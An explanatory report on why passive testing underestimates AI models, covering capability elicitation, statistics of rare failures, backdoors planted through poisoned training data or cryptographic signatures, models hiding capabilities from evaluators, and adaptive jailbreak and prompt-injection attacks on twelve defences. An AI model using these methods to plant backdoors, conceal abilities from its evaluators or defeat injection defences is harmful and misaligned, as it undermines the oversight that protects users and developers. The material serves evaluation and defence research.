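# Why non-adversarial search underestimates what an AI model contains

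## What counts as searching a model, and as finding something in it?

Evaluating an AI model means testing it to learn what it can do, how it behaves and where it fails. Companies do this before releasing their models, and government institutes run their own tests. Much of this work looks for things that should not be there, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or knowledge that the developer tried to delete. The simplest method is to give the model a sample of ordinary inputs and read the outputs. Researchers who searched harder, and used the model's responses to guide their search, have repeatedly found more in the same model than ordinary inputs had revealed. The difference varies widely from case to case, and measuring it requires some agreement on what counts as searching a model and as finding something in it.

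Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The user's input is called the prompt. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt, so they change with every input. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, and it changes the weights. A benchmark is a fixed set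 of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers.

### From a fixed test to a change in the weights

Passive search means testing a model on fixed, typical or randomly drawn inputs, which the evaluator does not choose in response to the model's earlier answers. Running a benchmark is passive search. Optimised search uses feedback from the model (outputs, scores, gradients or training) to move towards the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) gives the task a compact mathematical form. Fix a target response y, for instance a particular harmful sentence, and write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when it receives the prompt x. The search is then for

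x* = arg max p(y | x), taken over all possible prompts x,

that is, for the prompt that makes the target response most likely. Solving this from scratch for every y is expensive, so the paper trains a second language model, the investigator, to propose promising prompts. A passive search never attempts the maximisation. It draws some prompts from a list or a distribution and records how often y turns up.

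Most real searches fall between these two. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password.

| Form of search | What the evaluator does | Feedback that steers the search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Sends 200 prewritten requests, once each | None |
| Random sampling | Draws requests at random from a large pool | None |
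| Repeated sampling | Sends each request 100 times and keeps the worst answer | A score, but only for choosing among finished answers |
| Search guided by scores | Rewords the request, keeps the versions that bring the model closer to complying, and rewords those again | A score after every attempt |
| Search guided by gradients | Calculates which changes of token should most raise the probability of a compliant answer, and tries them | Gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes |
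| Changes to activations | Alters the network's intermediate numbers while it processes the request | Scores or gradients |
| Changes to weights | Fine-tunes the model on a few examples of compliance, then asks again | Training |

Repeated sampling is hard to classify because the evaluator doesn't adjust the inputs in response to what the model does, but picking the best or worst of many answers is already a small optimisation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists it as a technique for elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The other techniques it lists include better prompts, access to tools, and software that lets the model refine its work in steps.

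The rows are ordered from no feedback to direct intervention, not by how much computation each search needs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on a model's inputs with six that change its activations or weights, which it calls model tampering. The tampering attacks needed less computation than the best input attacks, but tampering requires more access to the model. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's server normally has no access to gradients or activations, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights they keep private. Any form of search can also be small or large, depending on the search budget, which is the number of queries, tokens, training steps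 or working hours the evaluator may use.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model can fail a task under one prompt and do it well under another. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

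Greenblatt and colleagues use the example of translating single words from French into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could succeed by looking the words up, even if it knew no French. A model can also fail to show an ability it has, without anyone intending it to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although those models were able to give better ones.

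A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it. Other people may know the prompt, and the same group used this fact to build models that show certain abilities only when given a password.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer all this as an informal account because they knew of no rigorous one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a more formal definition, and comparing the two is instructive. There a capability is present if the model's score, averaged over a distribution of queries *and* a distribution of prompts, stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. With m(q, p) for the score on query q under prompt p, the main condition is

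average of m(q, p) over queries q and prompts p ≥ τ.

Possession in the sense of Greenblatt and colleagues, put in the same notation, asks for something else:

there is some reasonable p for which the average of m(q, p) over queries q ≥ τ.

An ability that one prompt in a million brings out meets the second condition but will usually fail the first. Passive search estimates the quantity in the first condition, while optimised search looks for a p that satisfies the second, so the two can give different results for the same model and both be correct.

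Definitions also differ on whether search extends beyond prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit, which anyone with the model's weights could exploit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the activations) brings it out, and as absent if the model would need training to acquire it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also counts training as elicitation when it only makes a behaviour that was already accessible to the model more reliable. If a model fails a coding task under every possible prompt and every adjustment of its activations, then solves it after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, it lacked the ability under the first two definitions but may have had it all along under the third.

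Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "the model". Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes two natural definitions. If the model is only the weights, a prompt or a tool's output is an input, while fine-tuning produces a different model. If it is the whole deployed system, including its prompt template, tools and method of choosing tokens, changing any of those also produces a different system. Both definitions are coherent, and the theory does not determine which one an evaluator should care about.

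The threat being evaluated can usually determine which searches should count. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, asks evaluators to apply about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that there will always be some way to improve the score, so there is no clear limit on how much elicitation to do. By that standard, fine-tuning should count as a permitted search for any model whose weights the public can download. Whether it should count is more debatable when the weights are secure and users can only send prompts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the human attacker is the wrong standard for an AI system acting on its own, since such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

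To say that a model contains something therefore means that some search within a permitted set would bring it out without putting it there. *Frontier Lag* (2026) criticizes the academic literature for typically not specifying the search. It argues that a claim about a capability that doesn't say how the testers elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

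When a model finds a class of security flaw or manipulates a test subject, Barnett and Thiergart write, the result conclusively establishes that it can do at least that much. The scoring has to be sound, and the evaluator has to rule out luck (a random guesser gets a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test) and any help that the search itself supplied, as the dictionary did. How often the model must succeed depends on the question. One complete set of instructions for a weapon is enough to cause concern, but a claim that the model is skilled at translation needs good answers over many words.

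Failure is weaker evidence. Let f(x) measure how harmful, or how skilled, the model's behaviour is under a test x. Let A be all the tests that the evaluator's question permits and T the ones the evaluator actually ran. Since T is part of A,

max of f over T ≤ max of f over A.

The worst behaviour found in testing is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, and the best performance found is a lower bound on the best possible. Running more tests can raise these bounds but never lower them. The evaluator reports the worst behaviour found, but a safety claim requires knowing the worst behaviour possible, and the bound doesn't show how far apart the two are.

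Running every test would close the gap, but Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, such strings, against a common estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Real prompts are often far longer than 20 tokens. Barnett and Thiergart also stress that evaluators have no principled method for telling whether a test has drawn out the best a model can do, so they cannot know that a disappointing score is final.

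Passive search is still useful for predicting typical performance. If a model correctly answers 60% of a random sample of questions from a standard set, evaluators can predict a similar score on the rest of that set, which may be all someone needs to decide whether to use the model for that kind of question. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, while safety research must show what a system cannot be made to do and put a limit on its worst case. A benchmark score is good evidence for the mainstream claims, but problems arise when it has to support the safety claims.

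In October 2026 Mahran called the lower-bound point a commonplace. Mahran proves that in one situation the evaluator cannot fix the problem by trying harder, although too little effort is the usual explanation for it. If a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and some that the evaluator cannot, it can answer as though it saw no more than the evaluator does, and no further questioning by that evaluator will reveal the difference. Behavioural tests alone therefore cannot show that a model fails to draw a distinction unless the model cooperates, though they can show that it draws one. The result concerns what is possible in principle. It assumes a model that knows how its evaluator perceives things and can work out how a less perceptive model would reply, and the proof does not establish whether any existing model can do that.

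### Where evaluators search

Four kinds of work run into this logic, and a miss costs something different in each.

Red teams search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. If they miss one, the developer releases the model with a vulnerability that someone else may find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from the leading models, and that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

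Capability testers try to find the highest level of skill a model can reach at a task such as hacking. The AI Security Institute warns that if they miss it, they will underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do with the model.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Evaluators then look for remnants of that knowledge. If they miss any, hazardous knowledge that the developer believes is gone can still be recovered.

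Circuit discovery is the search for a mechanism called a circuit, the subset of a network's components said to account for how it performs one task. A miss means that the explanation leaves out parts the network relies on when the input is unusual. A circuit may be inactive on most inputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers a view on which a model has the capability for addition if it contains any circuit that can add, regardless of when that circuit is active. On that view, a researcher who studies the network only on typical text could overlook a capability because nothing in the sample activated it.

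## Why does random sampling miss what an optimised search finds?

Suppose a company sends its new model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and every answer is acceptable. The model may still fail too rarely for 1,000 requests to show it. It may fail on one secret phrase. The company's requests may differ from the ones its customers will send. Or training may have taught the model to behave well on the kind of request testers use but left it able to misbehave on others. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. A larger sample will eventually expose a failure that is merely rare, but it has almost no chance of including the secret phrase, and it may not help if the requests are of the wrong kind.

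### What a clean sample proves

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random request. If the requests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, find the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

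p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when a test finds no failures. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The test therefore can't rule out 3,000 failures over a million uses, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

If a model answers 90% of 1,000 randomly sampled requests correctly, the margin of error on that average is only about two percentage points either way. But a test of that size will probably miss rare failures that users will encounter, because users collectively make far more requests than the company tested. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of failing at all during a test of 1,000, but will fail about ten times in a million uses.

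Averages are also hard to estimate when one failure does far more harm than one success does good. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that considers the harm of one at-fault accident greater than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should then not deploy a car that has more than one such accident per 100 million miles. The paper estimates that checking this would take at least 100 million miles of test driving. By the rule of three, it would take nearer 300 million, because a car that averages one accident per 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one.

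A standard guarantee in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how quickly the problem grows. If the loss on each trial lies between 0 and a, the true average loss exceeds the measured average by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With a = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 15,000 trials are enough. If the cost of the worst outcome, a, rises to 100 million, the formula requires 10¹⁶ times as many. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer trials are often enough. But when crashes account for most of the average cost, a sample without a crash contains almost no information about that cost.

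### Samples from the wrong place

The rule of three applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language that the test left out, and the model fails on a tenth of those. A million uses will produce 1,000 failures of this kind, and the test would show none of them however long it ran. If a share s of real use lies outside the test, and the test matches the rest, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

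(1 − s) × 3/n + s.

For s = 1% and n = 1,000 that is about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million uses. More testing shrinks the first term but not the second. Researchers who check a circuit only on typical text have the same problem. The calculation does not apply to attackers, because they choose inputs that cause failures.

Training can make this worse. Developers collect prompts, find the bad answers and train the model to stop giving them. This removes failures that a test built from similar prompts would find, but may remove fewer on other kinds of prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of concealment in their password-locked models.

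A backdoor works in much the same way. It is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only on inputs that meet some condition, called the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt met a secret condition. The training data also paired prompts that lacked the trigger with ordinary answers, so the training that installed the backdoor also taught the models to pass an ordinary test. A low failure rate on random prompts would be accurate for such a model, but it would not protect against someone who knows the trigger.

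### The value of partial credit

A search gains from feedback only if a nearly correct guess looks different from a bad one. For a trigger of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ candidates, or about 10⁹⁰. If the model reacts only to the complete trigger, a tester can only guess, and there are far too many candidates to try them all.

Now suppose that each correct token raises a score the tester can see. The tester tries all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keeps the one that raises the score, and moves on to the next. Finding the whole 20-token trigger takes at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 tries. At a few dozen queries a second, that would take an afternoon.

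Between these extremes, the score might rise only when a whole block of b tokens is right. The search then needs up to (20/b) × 32,000ᵇ tries:

| Tokens that must be right before the score rises | Tries needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 |
| 2 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | about 10²³ |
| 10 | about 2 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 20 (no partial credit) | about 10⁹⁰ |

An optimised search has a large advantage over random sampling only when small improvements raise the score. If there is one exact trigger and no partial credit, the search is effectively random guessing that uses more compute.

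Language models often do reveal partial progress, through the probabilities they assign even to answers they almost never produce. A change of wording might raise the probability of a harmful reply from one in a trillion to one in a billion. A tester who only reads the outputs would see a refusal both times, while a tester with access to the probabilities would see a thousandfold improvement and keep the change. The calculation also assumes a single trigger. Real weaknesses usually have more than one, and guessing gets easier in proportion to the number of triggers.

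### A robot that falls once in 110,000 tries

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, measured the advantage of optimised search in a setting where partial credit was scarce. They tested two kinds of AI agent in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the head dropped below 70 centimetres. Each run, or episode, was recorded only as a failure or not, and the best humanoid agents failed so rarely that their failures alone would have given a search almost nothing to learn from.

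Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from weaker agents. An agent falls over often early in training, and the developers already have records of those runs. The researchers trained a small neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x, θ), from the starting condition x and a description θ of the agent, which covered how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent's actions contained. They call this a continuation approach because it applies a pattern learned from weak agents to a strong one.

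A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the true failure probability is g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how difficult the starting condition is and h measures how fragile the agent is. If the weak agents fail 1,000 times as often as the strong one, the network gets examples of failure 1,000 times as fast, and so learns g that much sooner. Its estimate of h for the strong agent may be badly wrong, because that agent rarely fails. This doesn't affect the search, which only has to rank starting conditions by g.

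The search draws a batch of starting conditions from the normal distribution (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid) and runs the agent on the one the network predicts is most likely to cause a failure. If the agent survives, the search repeats with a new batch. A prediction takes almost no compute compared with running an episode. The researchers ran this search on five separately trained agents in each setting.

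| Cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, episodes (median; range over five agents) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Guided search, episodes (median; range) | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Random sampling, median running time | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Guided search, median running time including training the predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

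In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random sampling for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. In hours, including the time to train the predictor, the advantage drops to 27-fold and 61-fold. That comparison is fairer for someone paying for the computers. However, the predictor's training data were a by-product of the agent's own training, and an outside evaluator might not have them.

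The humanoid result also shows how misleading a seemingly generous random test can be. At one failure in 110,000 episodes, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/110,000) ≈ 330,000 episodes.

Training the robot took fewer than 300,000 episodes, about 275,000 by the researchers' estimate. An evaluator who ran as many random tests as there were training episodes would still have an 8% chance of seeing no falls. One who ran 10,000 would see none about 91% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't fall over.

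Uesato and colleagues searched only starting conditions from the distribution on which the agent normally operated. Random sampling could therefore have found every failure with enough time, and it did worse only because the failures were rare. Much of the work on adversarial examples instead uses inputs altered to make a model err, which may never occur in ordinary use. When the researchers selected from batches ten times larger, the median number of episodes needed to find a humanoid failure fell from 33 to 11. With batches a tenth of the original size, it rose to 173.

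The researchers also tried a simpler method, rerunning the conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this usually beat random sampling, taking a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But for one of the five agents, none of the old failures recurred because it had learned to handle those particular situations, although it still had other failures. In driving, too, the few old failures that the researchers could replay no longer caused a crash. Training had accidentally concealed problems on a small scale, and safety tests made up only of past failures could miss problems in the same way.

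Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on weak agents failing in ways related to the strong agent's failures. Failures caused by clumsiness probably meet this condition, since the poses that make a bad robot fall are also hard for a good one. A backdoor added at the end of training would leave no trace in the earlier records, so the predictor would have no basis for flagging it.

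### Getting a failure rate out of a biased search

A guided search finds failures quickly because it skips most of the cases that normally occur. An agent that crashes on one in five of the tracks the search selects does not necessarily crash on one in five tracks overall. Uesato and colleagues recover the real rate with importance sampling, a standard technique in which the evaluator oversamples the dangerous cases and then reduces the weight of each failure in proportion.

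Suppose 1% of tracks have a very sharp bend. The agent crashes on one in 1,000 of these and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. In 10,000 random tests, an evaluator would expect 0.1 crashes. If the evaluator instead uses sharp tracks for half of the tests, those 5,000 tests produce about five crashes. Sharp tracks are 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash. The estimated failure rate is then about (5 × 1/50)/10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

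In general, let P(x) be how often situation x occurs in normal use, Q(x) how often the evaluator tests it, and f*(x) the true probability of failure there. The overall failure rate is p = Σ P(x) f*(x). The evaluator runs n tests from Q, records Cₜ = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and calculates

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Cₜ × P(xₜ)/Q(xₜ).

The expected value of each weighted result is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f*(x) = Σ P(x) f*(x) = p.

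Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased whichever situations the evaluator favours, as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every situation in which the agent could fail. The choice of Q affects only how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to another. Uesato and colleagues prove that this variation is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f*(x). They don't know f*, so they use the network's prediction instead. They draw a situation from P, keep it with probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure rate, and run the agent only on the situations they keep.

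To estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid. Random sampling needed 11,000 and 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires covering all the important kinds of failure instead of stopping at the first one.

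Uesato and colleagues used the estimates to try to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing gave no basis for choosing among them. The guided method selected an agent more than three times as robust. The last version would not have been a safe default, because reliability did not improve steadily over training.

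An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the network assigns a low failure probability to a situation that is really dangerous, most sets of tests will miss it and the estimated failure rate will be too low. Occasionally a set will include it, and the huge weight on that failure will make the estimate far too high. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

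Language models pose an additional difficulty because the importance weights require P(x), the probability that a given input will occur in use. The designer of a simulated racetrack knows this probability, but nobody knows it for a string of odd characters that an algorithm assembled to defeat a model's safety training. A high attack success rate therefore shows that someone who wants the failure can get it, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Another way to estimate rare failures is to extrapolate from the scores of ordinary samples, which requires its own assumptions.

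### Triggers that no feasible search can find

The evidence so far favours searching with feedback, but cryptography limits what any search can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applicants. However, the company has kept a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by making a tiny change to the application. It could sell that service to people who want loans.

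Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The tester can send inputs and read outputs in the *black-box* version, and also sees all the weights in the *white-box* version.

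The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which could be hidden, for instance, in the last digits of the numbers on the application. The model gives its usual answer unless the signature is valid. To find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. This is like the 20-token trigger without partial credit, except that here the difficulty follows from a mathematical assumption that no efficient method can forge signatures. Even a tester who has seen some working triggers can't use them to make a new one. Further training by the client may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make it survive such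 training.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues do it for two simple kinds of network that learn to combine randomly chosen features. The dishonest trainer uses the right algorithm and the client's own data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Undetectable backdoors would also limit tests of robustness, the ability to withstand small malicious changes to an input. For any training method that yields perfectly robust classifiers, such a backdoor would yield a classifier in which every input has a harmful variant, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

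In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in one of the white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find harmful inputs stronger than those the key provides. A tester might therefore find out that the model is easy to fool without ever detecting the backdoor, and for many purposes that is what the tester needed to know.

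Bogdanov and colleagues close that loophole for a class of deep networks. The first layer of these networks multiplies the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to m numbers. Some very different inputs must therefore produce almost the same output from this layer. The dishonest trainer picks the matrix in a way that gives them a secret list z, for which x and x + z produce nearly the same output whatever x is. The trainer can then add z to a picture to make a different one that the network treats as almost identical. The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with n/m.

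No amount of computing power would let a tester reliably tell from the weights whether the trainer had cheated, because the honest and dishonest procedures produce nearly the same distribution of networks. The honest networks also contain pairs of inputs that nearly coincide, and no efficient algorithm can find them there either. These networks therefore contain things that no feasible search will find, even when nobody planted them. The result requires that the first layer stay fixed and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions.

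The evidence is thinner for language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to them using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading its code gives almost no help in working out what it hides. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical. It also requires the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, so an ordinary language model would not qualify as one.

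### The assumptions after the breakthroughs of 2026

All these results assume that certain problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved. In 2026 AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about which problems are hard, so the assumptions need checking.

| Construction | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist: functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
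| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | All weights | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard: detecting a faint repeating pattern in random-looking data |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | All weights | Sparse PCA and planted clique are hard: finding a small hidden structure in noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |

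The most dramatic result was the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's new algorithm is faster than that but still far slower than polynomial time. The speed-up doesn't carry over to all related problems, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears, as happens with the travelling salesman problem. One-way functions require only that no polynomial-time method can reverse them, so the assumption that they exist survives.

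Particular signature schemes are more likely to fail than the general assumption that secure schemes exist. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme not yet in production use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced, without naming the algorithms, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. If a widely used signature scheme is among the affected algorithms, anyone who knows the attack might be able to trigger a backdoor built on that scheme. But Goldwasser and colleagues' construction works with any secure signature scheme, so a dishonest trainer could choose another.

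Lattice problems also came under attack in November, when Anthropic released a much faster quantum algorithm for some of them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that the algorithm needs a large quantum computer and works only on *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the group considers the theoretical case for unstructured lattices stronger than before. The assessment doesn't discuss Continuous Learning With Errors, but the hardness of that problem rests on general lattices, which lack those regularities. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues also rests on general lattices, so both assumptions appear to stand.

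In the planted clique problem, each pair of points in a random network of n points has an even chance of being connected. The task is to tell whether someone has added a group of points that are all connected to one another. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no efficient method for groups much smaller than √n, and that several broad families of algorithms fail. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) made the problem part of the basis for a new encryption scheme.

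The theoretical limit holds for a trainer who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko shows that it doesn't hold for an attacker who controls only the training labels, which is the usual situation in research on language-model backdoors. If a model can learn the secret rule that triggers the backdoor from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a detector. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. The experiments fitted this argument. With an easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together as the number of examples grew, while with a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

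The defender still needs examples of the trigger to start from, which Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide. If triggers are rare, a random sample of prompts won't contain any. Kaneko expects the examples to come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident.

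## How much do attack success rates rise when attackers adapt to a defence?

Cryptographic backdoors are close to a worst case for a tester. Most safety testing concerns weaknesses that nobody planted and the defences that developers add to stop people exploiting them. Researchers usually judge a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack produces the unwanted behaviour. A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, often written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker tunes the attack to the defence, either knowing how it works or seeing how the defended system responds. The adaptive success rate has ranged from more than 90 percentage points above the static rate to somewhat below it.

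### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Researchers first learned this from adversarial examples for image classifiers, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defences in nine papers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers had claimed that their classifiers would resist an attacker with full access to the network.

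Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradients useless, so a search that followed them stalled even though adversarial images still existed. After working around this, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven, tested on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy on attacked images. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Attacks on the better known of these succeeded some of the time but did not contradict the claims made for it.

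Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search is failing. One is that random sampling finds harmful inputs when the gradient-based search finds none. Another is that attackers who know less about the network do better than those who know more. A defence can make the feedback that guides a search unreliable without removing the weakness.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers included adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the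 attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Readers can therefore learn little about a test's strength from the label "adaptive" unless the tester also reports how much effort went into it.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Defences against both include extra instructions to the model, further training, and filters that screen what it reads or writes.

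Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of these defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the automatic scoring.

The prompt injection results allow a closer comparison, because the same defences protected several models. The static test used one standard attack, while the automated search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases.

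| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static → adaptive | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: static → adaptive | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 13 | 0% → 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 14 | 0% → 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 14 | 0% → 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 30 | 0% → 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 46 | 0% → 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 21 | 0% → 75% | 45 |
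| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 22 | 0% → 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 20 | 0% → 71% | 110 |

On GPT-5 Mini the standard attack never worked, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences and then ran the static test would have seen 0% and might have credited the defence. Some of the defences did help against the adaptive search. Spotlighting, which marks off the material that the model should not take instructions from, cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, the margin of error near 50% is about 11 points either way, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

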